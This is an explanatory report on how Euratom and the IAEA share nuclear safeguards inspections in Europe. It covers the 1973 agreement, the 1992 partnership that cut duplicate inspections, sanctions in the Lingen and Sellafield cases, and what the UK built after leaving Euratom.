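Euratom and seven of its members signed the agreement with the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The seven were the five original members without nuclear weapons, plus Denmark and Ireland, which had joined that January. The agreement, INFCIRC/193, follows the IAEA's model closely but usually refers to Euratom where the model refers to the state.

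Both inspectorates made concessions. Article 3 requires Euratom to cooperate with the IAEA to establish that nobody has diverted material to nuclear weapons, so Euratom took on part of the IAEA's task in addition to its own. The IAEA agreed to make full use of Euratom's system but, as in the model agreement, kept the right to take its own measurements.

A protocol to the agreement divides the work.

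| Stage | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a plant | Collects the information with an agreed questionnaire | Examines it jointly with Euratom |
| Rules for inspecting the plant | Proposes inspection methods and effort | Prepares the final document with Euratom |
| Accounts | Collects and analyses operators' reports, keeps central accounts and reports monthly to the IAEA | Keeps its own inventory and sends Euratom a statement twice a year |
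| Before an inspection | States the number, type and contents of the items it will inspect | Uses this information to decide whether it needs to attend |
| Samples | Takes them from randomly selected batches | Normally takes its own from the same batches at the same time |
| Afterwards | Sends its working papers, or a report if the IAEA was absent | Tells Euratom its results and conclusions |

National governments play little part in this chain, although they can send representatives to accompany IAEA inspectors. The agreement also treats the non-nuclear-weapon members as one territory for accounting purposes, so fuel that a German factory sells to a Belgian reactor counts as a domestic shipment rather than an export.

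A shipment of fuel from Germany to France leaves this territory, so Euratom must notify the IAEA if the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram. But the agreement exempts transfers within Euratom from the ad hoc inspection that the IAEA may otherwise make before an export. This is reasonable if the IAEA trusts Euratom, whose inspectors cover both countries. The IAEA can still examine the fuel during a routine inspection in Germany.

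### Watching and measuring

The protocol contains the rules on simultaneous inspection and observation that Japan later obtained for itself.

The IAEA loses little by taking samples from the same batches as Euratom, as long as nobody can predict or influence which containers the inspectors choose. In the earlier example, someone has emptied eight of the 100 plutonium containers in a store. If each inspectorate samples 13 containers, the chance that at least one of them finds an empty container is about 69% if they choose the same 13, and about 92% if they choose different ones. But the IAEA can count on the higher figure only if it accepts Euratom's results as its own. If it relies only on its own 13 samples, its chance is about 69% either way, and sharing batches lets it compare the two sets of measurements for errors. The protocol leaves the two bodies to agree on the method of random selection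 in advance.

The protocol also limits how much the IAEA inspects. For plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the IAEA's agreement sets a maximum in person-days a year:

maximum = 30 × √E

Here E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. A plant that handles 1,600 kg of plutonium a year has a maximum of 1,200 person-days. The maximum never falls below 450 person-days, the result for 225 kg. Within that limit, Euratom and the IAEA agree on an estimate for each plant that takes account of Euratom's own work. This estimate is the actual ceiling under normal conditions. It depends on Euratom doing its agreed share of the work, just as Japan's ceiling depends on the Japanese system doing its share.

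As in Japan, IAEA inspectors may do more than observe only if the two sides have listed the check beforehand or it is urgent and unforeseen. They may bring their own measuring equipment, and the IAEA pays for any additional measurements and samples they request.

The weakness is that Euratom has to agree to the list. If the IAEA wanted to measure a third of the containers in a store and Euratom thought observation was enough, the IAEA could not simply add the measurements to the document, nor could it easily call them "unforeseen" later. A Liaison Committee of representatives from both bodies exists partly to settle such arguments. It meets at least once a year, and officials also meet at a lower level to deal with individual plants. If the IAEA thinks Euratom is not meeting its conditions, the committee must meet as soon as possible and may propose a new estimate of the inspection effort.

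The committee cannot decide for the IAEA whether its evidence is sufficient. If the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its Board of Governors can still report the matter to the Security Council, as under the model agreement. That threat gives Euratom a strong reason to allow the measurements, although a report would be a severe response to a disagreement about sampling.

### Why it took until 1977

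The agreement took effect on 21 February 1977, nearly four years after it was signed. Under Article 25, it could not take effect until Euratom and all seven states had notified the IAEA in writing that they had completed their own procedures.

Denmark and Ireland had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, but the other five did so only in May 1975. The Commission then had to update its reporting rules, which dated from 1959 and 1960, and adopted new ones in October 1976. These steps probably explain much of the delay, though arguments about how the two inspectorates would work together may also have contributed. Such arguments continued after 1977 because the agreement left many practical details to the subsidiary arrangements.

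### France, Britain and later members

France and the United Kingdom needed separate agreements because both had nuclear weapons. Britain had joined Euratom in 1973, and its agreement with Euratom and the IAEA took effect in August 1978. France's took effect on 12 September 1981. Both countries voluntarily offered selected plants for IAEA inspection, while Euratom continued to cover all civil material. A French fuel factory might therefore see Euratom inspectors regularly and IAEA inspectors rarely or never. The offers made the system look a little fairer to countries without nuclear weapons, though it remained unequal.

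Britain has since left Euratom. The 1973 agreement has grown from seven states to 26, which is every EU member except France. A new member's earlier agreement with the IAEA is suspended once the state has told the IAEA that its procedures are complete and Euratom has told the IAEA that it is ready to apply its safeguards there.

Additional Protocols for France and the non-nuclear-weapon members took effect on 30 April 2004. In the non-nuclear-weapon members, the protocol gave governments a larger part in reporting because it also covers buildings that contain no nuclear material. For each nuclear site, the government names a representative who sends the Commission a description of the site and updates it by 1 April each year. Operators are responsible for the accuracy of the information about their installations, while the government is responsible for buildings without nuclear material.

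### The present regulation

The Commission replaced its main safeguards regulation, 302/2005, on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 review found that the old rules worked but had gradually become less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. The new regulation includes forms for types of installation that Europe is only now preparing to use, such as deep underground repositories for spent fuel.

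It also requires the operators of larger new plants to send the Commission a preliminary description as soon as they have settled the main design options. Leaving room for a camera is much easier before the concrete is poured. The complete description is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives, and the Commission's inspectors have six months to send their initial comments. An operator who waited until the last day could receive those comments less than three weeks before the material arrived.

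The regulation reduces paperwork for small users. A national authority can ask to group laboratories and other small holders into a single accounting unit and report for all of them. Their combined stock may not exceed one effective kilogram, which is equivalent to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The authority must make sure that every holder takes an inventory and can support its figures with records, so national officials still do some of the work even where Euratom has direct powers.

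The change is not complete. The new forms for describing plants have applied since 16 December 2025, but those for regular accounting reports will not apply until 16 October 2028. According to a Council of the European Union document, the 2005 guidelines will continue to guide operators until the Commission adopts updated ones.

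## How did the IAEA and Euratom reduce duplicate inspections?

The 1973 agreement required the IAEA to avoid unnecessary duplication of Euratom's work. But for the first 15 years after the agreement took effect, both organizations sent inspectors to the same plants to do the same jobs or to watch each other do them. In 1990–91 the IAEA was spending about 3,000 person-days a year in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states. By early 1995 it had cut this to about 1,200, partly through a new division of labour called the New Partnership Approach.

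### Watching and working together

The IAEA and Euratom originally used one of two arrangements, depending on the type of plant. Under "observation", Euratom inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched. In "joint teams", inspectors from both bodies worked together.

Neither arrangement saved the IAEA much time. An inspector who watched a colleague weigh containers for six hours still spent six hours at the plant. Both arrangements also tied IAEA inspectors to Euratom's timetable. Euratom has its own duties, such as checking that operators use material as declared. If it visited a plant more often than the IAEA's criteria required, an IAEA inspector who joined every visit did more than the IAEA needed.

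*Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, gives the IAEA's annual inspection time at three fuel factories. Joint teams used 650 IAEA person-days at one plant making mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, and about 400 at another. The larger figure equals nearly two IAEA inspectors at the plant every day of the year. Observation at a plant making low-enriched uranium fuel took 450 person-days. That was more than at the second mixed-oxide plant, although a state would have to enrich the uranium much further to make a bomb.

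These were extreme cases, but they accounted for about half of the IAEA's 3,000 person-days. Fuel factories as a group took 60% of the inspection effort under the agreement, although they were only seven of roughly 130 facilities.

The IAEA and Euratom reviewed their arrangements in 1991 and concluded that the IAEA was inspecting far more intensively inside Euratom than outside it. The model agreement was meant to have the opposite effect, with a strong accounting system reducing the IAEA's inspections.

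The IAEA and Euratom were also duplicating laboratory work. In 1990, the IAEA took more than 300 samples during inspections within Euratom and sent them to its own laboratory, while Euratom sent its samples to another. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of over 600, and estimate that about half would have been enough. The two bodies were developing separate video surveillance systems as well.

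### The agreement of 28 April 1992

The Liaison Committee set up a working group in September 1991 to look for ways to cooperate better. In April 1992 the group recommended ending both observation and joint teams. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed an agreement to that effect in Brussels on 28 April. Its main elements were:

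- common inspection plans, procedures and instruments;
- equipment in place of inspectors wherever possible;
- one job, one person, with quality checks so that each body could still reach its own conclusion;
- shared laboratories, to reduce the number of samples;
- joint research and training.

Joint teams had often divided tasks informally before 1992. For example, one inspector might check 40 fuel assemblies while the other examined the ledger. The agreement made this practice a rule and added the quality checks.

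The practical details took longer. A technical group began work on them in July 1992. According to Hansard (1993), a British minister told Parliament in November 1993 that negotiations had made considerable progress but were continuing. Later that month the IAEA and Euratom agreed on revised working arrangements for the Liaison Committee.

Plant operators would benefit from the change because they would have fewer inspectors on site and a single set of procedures to follow, making conflicting demands from the two inspectorates less likely. In return, operators would give precise advance notice of production runs and shipments so that the inspectorates could plan fewer and better-timed visits.

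### A year at a reactor

A new scheme was meant to reduce duplicate inspections at light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. It covered the 40 such reactors that did not use mixed-oxide fuel. By 1995 the IAEA and Euratom had agreed on the scheme and were preparing to gain experience with it at selected reactors.

Each reactor would have one physical inventory verification and three interim inspections a year, plus any visits needed to verify shipments of spent fuel. Inspectors might come to a Belgian reactor for interim inspections in January, April and July, then verify the inventory in October, when the operator had opened the reactor to refuel it. The interval of about three months matches the IAEA's usual time limit for detecting a loss of spent fuel.

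At an interim inspection, inspectors mainly need to confirm that nobody has removed spent fuel since the last visit. Cameras can record what happens between visits, so one competent inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom can do the inspection, or the two bodies can share these inspections equally.

The 40 reactors would need 120 interim inspections a year. If the IAEA had previously attended all of them and now attended half, it would make 60 fewer visits a year.

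The IAEA would make fewer visits to the reactor, but its staff would still review the recordings with Euratom's safeguards staff at their base in Luxembourg.

### When a Euratom inspector changes the camera

If a Euratom inspector goes to the Belgian reactor alone in April and replaces the camera unit, the IAEA needs to know that the old unit was at the reactor for those three months and that nobody has altered the recording.

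The unit is sealed, so the Euratom inspector can exchange it without opening it. An intact seal does not show where the camera was, so the unit also needs an attached device that indicates where someone installed and removed it. This makes it harder to pass off a recording from another place as one from the reactor. In 1995 the protection was incomplete, since work on a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems was continuing.

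*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the IAEA's general conditions for sharing equipment with operators and with national or regional authorities. Tolk and Zendel favour sharing because it can reduce costs and expose fewer inspectors to radiation. But they write that the partner "must be viewed as a potential adversary" unless the IAEA's Director General orders otherwise.

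The IAEA must analyse how an adversary with the resources of a state might defeat the equipment. The adversary is assumed to know everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It is also assumed that the adversary can probably obtain a copy to practise on and can make a perfect replacement for a damaged casing. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement.

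The equipment stays inside a sealed casing that would show any tampering. The partner cannot reach it without an IAEA inspector present, and only the IAEA may install new software. This is stricter than the 1992 partnership's scheme for reactors, under which a Euratom inspector could handle the closed unit alone. The IAEA can accept equipment that does not meet every condition if the parties agree on additional safeguards for that case.

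The data also need protection after they leave the camera. The equipment can use a secret key to calculate a code from each picture and its timestamp. Someone who alters the picture but doesn't have the key cannot produce a matching code. The equipment has to add the code before the data reach any cable or computer an adversary can access.

A valid code shows only that the data came from that instrument at that time. If someone hides a radioactive source beside a detector, the detector will send an authentic but misleading reading. The IAEA therefore has to protect the instrument's surroundings as well, or make other measurements that would expose the trick.

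Sharing results too early is another risk. Suppose a container holds 10.0 kg of plutonium but the shared detector reads 10.2 kg because of measurement error. An operator who sees the reading before declaring the contents can declare 10.2 kg and use the nonexistent 0.2 kg to conceal a loss elsewhere. Tolk and Zendel therefore advise the IAEA to withhold the data until the operator has declared the contents.

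Inspectors can also use the operator's instruments. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that gives inspectors an exact, authenticated copy of an instrument's data without disturbing the plant. The device cannot detect changes made to the data before it receives them, so it connects as close to the sensor as possible. Engineers tested it with Euratom's remote data collection system at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England.

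### Partnership or delegation?

Blix told the Board of Governors in June 1992 that he expected member states to accept the new approach if it was a genuine partnership, but not if it was "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions.

One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the IAEA would still have sound evidence if its partner were dishonest. At the Belgian reactor it probably would, if the camera worked and the seals and location device were reliable. But if the camera failed and only Euratom had visited that quarter, the IAEA would have little evidence of its own for the period. It would have to verify the fuel again or accept Euratom's word, which Blix had ruled out.

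The same problem arises when inspectors divide up the work at an inventory. If a Euratom inspector checks 40 fuel assemblies and conceals that four are dummies, an IAEA inspector who rechecks ten at random has a 70% chance of including at least one dummy. With five rechecks, the chance is 43%. Rechecking more assemblies gives the IAEA better evidence but saves it less work, so the value of "one job, one person" depends heavily on how much of the job the IAEA repeats.

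Blix's distinction was partly political. If the IAEA had simply adopted Euratom's findings, other governments could have revived the old Soviet complaint about self-inspection.

### Where the savings came from

Thorstensen and Chitumbo report large reductions in the IAEA's effort at the three fuel factories.

| Plant | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
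| Low-enriched uranium fuel, Germany | 450 | 65 | 385 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel, first plant | 650 | 330 | 320 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel, second plant | 410 | 290 | 120 |
| Total | 1,510 | 685 | 825 |

Sharing tasks explains only part of the reduction. At the German plant, dividing the same work equally with Euratom would have cut the IAEA's effort from 450 person-days to 225 at best. The IAEA reached 65 by also limiting inspections mainly to those its criteria required and sending one inspector to each interim inspection. It could have made some of these cuts without any partnership.

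At the first mixed-oxide plant, the inspectorates abandoned a labour-intensive scheme for following and balancing mixes of material, but the plant was also not fully operating. The figure for the second plant is for 1993. The IAEA expected to reach 150 once new equipment was in place, with inspectors visiting four or five days a month instead of being there continuously.

The overall reduction from 3,000 to 1,200 person-days is even harder to interpret, because two large facilities also shut down. The three fuel factories account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved. The other 975 came from the closures and from changes elsewhere, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say how much came from each.

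Person-days also measure the IAEA's effort, not how much it can detect. Thorstensen and Chitumbo maintain that the IAEA still did everything its criteria required. This is plausible, but both worked in the department whose results they described. The stronger argument is that much of the earlier effort had gone into watching other inspectors, so the IAEA could stop that work without losing much evidence. It used some of the savings for new safeguards work in the former Soviet Union.

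### The dispute over audits

The partnership was based on Euratom continuing to send inspectors, but in the 2000s the European Commission began to reconsider how often to send them. On 30 April 2004, the day before ten countries joined the European Union, it adopted a new approach to safeguards. The Commission planned, among other things, to audit operators' accounting systems and revise the basic frequency of inspections.

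An audit examines how an operator keeps accounts. At a fuel factory, auditors might check whether staff calibrate the scales on schedule, investigate discrepancies and correct mistakes. They could discover why a scale had read low all year, which an inspector who only compared a few containers with the ledger might miss. But an audit cannot confirm that a particular container still holds plutonium.

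Audits appealed to Euratom because it had ten more countries to cover and direct authority over operators, so improving operators' accounts could prevent errors at many plants. Audits were much less useful to the IAEA, since good procedures do not protect against a government that orders a diversion.

Fewer Euratom inspections could also shift work back to the IAEA. Under the 1990s reactor scheme, each body could carry out half of the 120 interim inspections. If Euratom had dropped its 60, the IAEA would have had to do them itself or accept less evidence, unless it changed its own requirements.

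The European Commission's *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006) records long negotiations over the plan. The Council, which represents the member governments, discussed it regularly from October 2004. In 2005 the Commission consulted eight governments individually, including those of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and met large operators to assess the effects of the audits.

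The European Commission says only that the IAEA was "kept informed", although the two were also working on a framework for future cooperation. This is a rather weak role for a partner whose own inspections might depend on the result. The summary omits the objections of governments and the IAEA, so it is hard to tell who forced which changes.

Britain, which then held the Council presidency, drafted a compromise document. The Council took note of a report on the new framework in December 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Council approval for report on Euratom safeguards* (2006). The Commission described this as a step towards an agreed approach.

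The Commission kept the idea of audits but spent several more years defining them. In a recommendation on operators' accounting systems, it noted that auditing would be one of its supervisory activities (European Commission, 2009). *The Role of NMAC Audits in Euratom Safeguards* (Alique Moya, Hill and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting framework, which defined an audit and set out criteria and a procedure. The Commission had consulted governments and operators widely on the framework.

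The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, written while Britain was still a member of Euratom, explains that Euratom inspectors checked the physical stock as well as operators' accounting systems and accounts.

### Fewer international inspections

The IAEA also came to need fewer routine inspections. World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* (2010) reported in January that the IAEA and the Commission had reached an agreement on introducing integrated safeguards in all EU non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. Integrated safeguards reduce routine inspections where the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion. The agreement probably eased the conflict over audits, since the IAEA needed Euratom's help with fewer visits.

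International inspections in Finland fell so much that the national nuclear regulator, STUK, now inspects more often than the international bodies. STUK reported for 2016 that international inspectors spent about 25 days a year there, which it attributed to the state-level approach in force since 2008. STUK's own programme was 40 inspections and 60 inspection days a year.

Finland kept its national system when it joined Euratom in 1995 because it still had obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finnish plants therefore have three inspectorates, but their work is not entirely duplicate. *Nuclear safeguards in Finland 2006* (Hämäläinen, 2007) describes a national plan to measure 129 spent fuel assemblies in 2007, over seven to nine inspection days, partly to collect independent data on the fuel before its final disposal. Nobody will be able to measure the fuel again once it is deep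 underground, so a mistake in the accounts could become permanent.

The European Commission says Euratom's new regulation, in force since July 2025, takes "a more graded approach". VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, still lists the 2009 recommendation on operators' accounting systems among European safeguards rules, so the basis for audits appears to remain in place.

In recent years Euratom has carried out around 60% of its inspections jointly with the IAEA. Many of the others are probably in France, where the IAEA inspects only a few plants.

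## What can Euratom do when an operator's accounts fail?

When an operator breaks Euratom's accounting rules, the European Commission can act against the company, its government or both. The IAEA cannot give orders to a company, so if a Belgian fuel factory lost track of a tonne of uranium, the IAEA would have to raise the matter with Euratom and the Belgian government. The Commission could send in administrators with authority over the factory's managers.

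Under Article 82 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), inspectors report any breach to the Commission, which may issue a directive requiring the government concerned to end it by a set date. The Commission must inform the Council, so the other member governments find out. If the government misses the date, the Commission or any member state concerned can go directly to the European Court of Justice, without the preliminary steps that EU law normally requires.

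Article 83 covers operators and lists four sanctions, from mildest to most severe:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board, which the Commission and the government choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

The list does not include fines. The last sanction would shut most plants, since a fuel factory cannot work without uranium.

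An appeal suspends any of these sanctions, even a warning, unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The treaty gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, so the judges can change a penalty as well as cancel it. The Commission has no police force, and the treaty leaves member states to ensure that sanctions are enforced.

### Three boxes of uranium from Lingen

On 8 May 1990, staff at Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, removed a box of uranium pellets from a pallet. They then mistakenly left the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, with three boxes of uranium still on it. Three days later, another employee was loading 72 empty containers for ANF's American parent company. He saw the radioactivity labels on the pallet's containers, but believed the containers were empty because of where they stood, and replaced the labels with ones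 marking them as empty.

An ordinary haulage firm drove the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. The parent company found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed anything from the boxes, and ANF informed the Commission the next day.

The boxes held 147 kg, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure in application of Article 83* (1990). If all of that was uranium oxide, it contained about 4.6 kg of uranium-235, or a sixteenth of a significant quantity. Neither the IAEA's model agreement nor Euratom's general rules would have required advance notice of the export, because the material came to less than 0.2 effective kilograms, but the Commission had set a stricter rule for this plant.

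The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. ANF's annual inventory that summer differed from its books by only about 0.1% of the stock. But the Commission blamed the mistake on a series of negligent acts and the lack of a second check that might have caught them. It considered a warning too mild, and on 1 August, 11 weeks after ANF had reported the mistake, it ordered four months of administration.

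The administrators could deal only with safeguards, but within that field they could read any document, enter any office and give any instruction to managers or staff. The German government agreed to the appointments in a letter of 15 August (European Commission, 1990), and the administrators' term began on 21 August.

ANF appealed on 6 October, which legally suspended the sanction. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) restored it on 7 December, two weeks before it was due to expire. The judges noted that ANF had received over 350 shipments from its parent since 1979 and returned the empty containers without a similar mistake, but also that ANF had not known its uranium was gone until someone else found it.

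The delay did little harm because ANF did not object to the administrators staying. A hostile company could have used the appeal to keep them out for two of their four months. ANF also argued that a sanction required an ongoing breach and that this sanction was disproportionate. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) addressed both arguments, two years after the administrators' term had ended.

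It is hard to tell how much the sanction itself improved the plant. ANF had already decided to mark emptied boxes and to check every load of empty containers with a radiation detector. Lower Saxony's environment ministry had visited on 29 May and ordered tighter security, well before the Commission acted. The Commission wanted the administrators to help set up a computerised monitoring system, but ANF said the system was due to be running in October anyway. The administrators probably did more to ensure that these changes were carried out than to prompt them.

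### The pond that nobody could measure

Sellafield, in north-west England, had a much older problem. Its B30 pond opened in 1959–60 to store spent fuel from Britain's Magnox reactors, and workers there also stripped off the fuel's metal cladding before reprocessing. By 2004 the pond held many tonnes of fuel, along with sludge from corroded fuel and cladding, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2004).

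*B30 Main Points*, the campaign group Greenpeace's summary of Commission papers, describes an open-air pond clouded by algae, with unidentified fuel in metal skips. Radiation limited each person's work there to less than an hour a day. The state-owned operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), estimated that the pond held 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, or more than 160 significant quantities, including about 400 kg, or 50 significant quantities, in the sludge.

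None of the usual ways of taking an inventory worked. Inspectors could not count the fuel assemblies because they could barely see them and some had fallen apart. A chemist can analyse a sample of a well-mixed liquid, but sludge may vary greatly from one part of a pond to another. BNFL could therefore enter only an estimate as its physical inventory. A 5% error in that estimate would be 65 kg of plutonium, or about eight significant quantities.

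Euratom could not confirm that all the plutonium in B30 was there. Nothing suggests that anyone took any, and the radiation would have made theft very dangerous. Mahony's *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* reports that Euratom's inspectors first visited in 1986 and came every year from 1991. After every inspection they told BNFL that they could not reach a satisfactory conclusion. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can ask the Court's president for an order within three days, but at B30 the obstacles were radiation and dirty water.

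On 30 March 2004 the Commission issued an Article 82 directive to the British government. According to the European Commission's *Nuclear safeguards* (2004), BNFL had broken the rules on both accounting and access, and Britain had until 1 June to submit an action plan. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the plan had to ensure that all the material was properly accounted for and accessible to inspectors. A draft of the directive also required a progress report every six months, according to Greenpeace.

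Britain sent a plan on 1 June. On 3 September the European Commission called the response inadequate in *Nuclear safety at Sellafield* (2004) and decided to take Britain to the Court. Loyola de Palacio, the energy commissioner, told reporters that the plan had "no clear timetable", no detail and no money, and called it a draft rather than a commitment.

The British government said it was surprised. A minister told Parliament that by 7 September the Commission had sent no formal or substantive reply to the plan (Hansard, 2004). A British spokeswoman said the detailed list of objections had arrived only on the day of the decision to sue. The government also argued that B30 posed no immediate danger and asked for patience, as Chapman (2004) reported in the newspaper *European Voice*.

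The plan did not commit anyone to much because it had no dates or budget, but the Commission had also let three months pass without explaining what was wrong with it. A fine was also a fairly remote threat, because the Court can normally fine a member state only in a second case, after the state has failed to comply with a first judgment.

The main failure was the 18-year delay between the first inconclusive inspection and the directive. B30 went on receiving spent fuel until 1992, so pressure in the 1980s might have kept some of that fuel out of the pond. By 2004 no quick remedy remained. BNFL's latest plan, from March 2003, would have taken ten years, and the government intended to measure the material only as workers removed it. Even if BNFL had kept to its schedule, Euratom would have waited until about 2013 for a full measurement. A court could order Britain to spend more money and set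 firm dates, but it could not make the sludge measurable in the meantime.

### The 2006 warning

The Commission next acted at Sellafield on 15 February 2006, when it issued a warning, the mildest Article 83 sanction, to British Nuclear Group Sellafield, the BNFL company that by then ran the site. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) covers accounting and reporting procedures across the whole site, including its newer reprocessing plant, THORP. The Commission did not find that any material had been lost or diverted.

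The warning required the company to correct the faults within four months and to prove within another six that the corrections worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. If the company failed, the Commission could take further legal action.

In late April the company asked a court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the demands. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2006. április 25-én benyújtott kereset* (2006), the Hungarian version of the case notice, records the request. The appeal suspended the warning. The deadlines were to run from the decision's publication, but the Commission did not publish it until September, so the deadlines apparently never bound the company.

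The European Commission and the company then put the court case on hold and negotiated. They met regularly, agreed on a programme of specific corrections and reviewed progress. Commission staff checked the company's final report on site and concluded that it had dealt with their concerns. On 3 August 2009 the Commission repealed the warning, as it explained in *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r. uchylającej decyzję Komisji* (2010), the Polish edition of its notice.

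This was a better result than at B30, since the Commission verified actual changes, but a process meant to take ten months took almost three and a half years. The warning cost the company nothing directly. According to The Independent's *Nuclear firms fined £4m for safety lapses that led to radioactive leaks*, however, the government was preparing to privatise the company's parent, which was bidding for large decommissioning contracts. An official finding that the company's nuclear accounts broke the law may therefore still have mattered.

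Oddly, Sellafield received a milder sanction than ANF, which had mislaid 147 kg of low-enriched uranium for a week. The Commission could point to one serious and undisputed mistake at ANF, while the faults at Sellafield lay in its procedures. Practical difficulties may also have played a part. ANF had about 200 employees. Putting Sellafield under administration would have required people able to direct safeguards at a vast site, and the consent of the government that owned it.

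### A leak of 160 kg and a difference of 30 kg

Two other events at Sellafield are easy to confuse with the warning. In spring 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe at THORP had leaked 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel. According to Cedrec's *Sellafield fined over leak* (2006), the liquid contained 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, and all of it had collected in a sealed concrete enclosure. Nobody was hurt. *British Nuclear Group Court Case Transcript and Sentence* records that the leak had gone unnoticed for eight months.

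The accounts should have revealed the leak much sooner. Over eight months, the plant lost an average of 20 kg of plutonium a month from its pipes and tanks. The leaked liquid contained 8 kg of plutonium for every tonne of uranium, so a plant that dissolved 400 tonnes of such fuel a year would handle about 270 kg of plutonium a month. At the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1% for reprocessing, σ for a monthly balance would be 2.7 kg. Errors in measuring the stock in the tanks would add to this, but a loss of 20 kg should still have stood out.

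British safety authorities blamed the leak on poor monitoring and management oversight, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. A criminal court fined the company £500,000, and the public body responsible for decommissioning withheld £2 million. Both penalties were for the leak, and Euratom could not have imposed either.

The other event was a report of missing plutonium. The environmental news service edie wrote that inspectors had found nearly 30 kg of plutonium "unaccounted for" at Sellafield in February 2005, before anyone discovered the leak. It added that this had not directly prompted the warning. The amount is nearly four significant quantities, but it has to be compared with the plant's measurement error.

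For the plant in the example, a year's throughput would be 3,200 kg of plutonium, and σ would be 32 kg. Even if nothing were missing, measurement error would produce an apparent shortage of 30 kg or more about one year in six. The same error could also hide a theft, so a difference of 30 kg is very weak evidence either way, and investigators would need to look at seals, camera recordings and the plant's own measurements.

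The leak shows that a large loss in the accounts can have an innocent cause. Twenty significant quantities of plutonium were missing from THORP's pipes and tanks, and all of it was on the floor of the enclosure. At Apollo, by contrast, the clean-up found only about a quarter of the missing uranium in the building.

### Would sanctions deter a government?

Euratom's sanctions seem best suited to a careless company whose government wants the problem solved. At Lingen, the German authorities cooperated and the company had already admitted its mistake. Progress was far slower at Sellafield, where the government owned the operator and would have had to pay for the clean-up of B30.

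Neither case shows what would happen if a government were secretly taking plutonium for a bomb. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to secretly take material from its own pond. A government set on diversion would not worry much about a warning to one of its companies. It could also refuse to agree on administrators or fail to enforce an order to surrender material.

A state diverting material would probably worry more about exposure. A directive would alert every other member government, and some might cut off nuclear trade or take the case to the Court themselves. The IAEA could also report the state to the Security Council. These consequences depend on inspectors noticing the diversion early, because the legal process is slow. In the Lingen case, the Court took two months to lift the suspension caused by an appeal, far longer than a state would need to turn plutonium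 metal into bomb parts.

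## What did the United Kingdom have to build when it left Euratom?

The United Kingdom left Euratom because it was leaving the European Union and its government regarded the two memberships as legally inseparable. According to *BREXATOM* (2019), few people realised at the time of the June 2016 referendum how many sectors this would affect.

Euratom had applied safeguards at every civil nuclear site in Britain since 1973, and it spent about 26% of its inspection person-days there. Utility Week reported that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear safety and security, had only nine of its 568 staff working on safeguards. The government therefore had to replace most of a working inspectorate by 29 March 2019, a deadline later moved to 31 December 2020.

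Leaving Euratom was easier for Britain because ONR's staff already knew the plants and because, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to place all its civil material under IAEA inspection. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement would find it harder.

### Replacing the law and the agreements

| What Euratom had supplied | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Legal duties for operators and powers for inspectors | Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 and detailed regulations made in 2019 |
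| Joint agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA | New voluntary offer agreement and Additional Protocol between Britain and the IAEA |
| Agreements with supplier countries | Agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, and one with Euratom itself |
| Inspectors and accountants | A new safeguards team at ONR |
| Central accounts and reports to the IAEA | A new computer system at ONR |
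| Equipment | New equipment costing about £0.9 million |
| Payment of some IAEA inspection costs | About £0.9 million a year from Britain |

Britain's main agreements with the IAEA depended on its membership of Euratom. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill* records a minister telling Parliament that they would "become ineffective" when Britain withdrew. Britain and the IAEA signed replacements on 7 June 2018. The new voluntary offer agreement covers civil material throughout the country, but Britain can still exclude plants for national security reasons.

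The supply agreements mattered more to industry. The Sizewell reactor, for example, uses American technology. Tom Greatrex, head of the Nuclear Industry Association, told MPs that without a new agreement with the United States, its operator might break the law just by exchanging technical information with the supplier (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Safeguards Bill (First sitting)*, 2017). Other countries were unlikely to sign such agreements unless Britain had a credible safeguards system.

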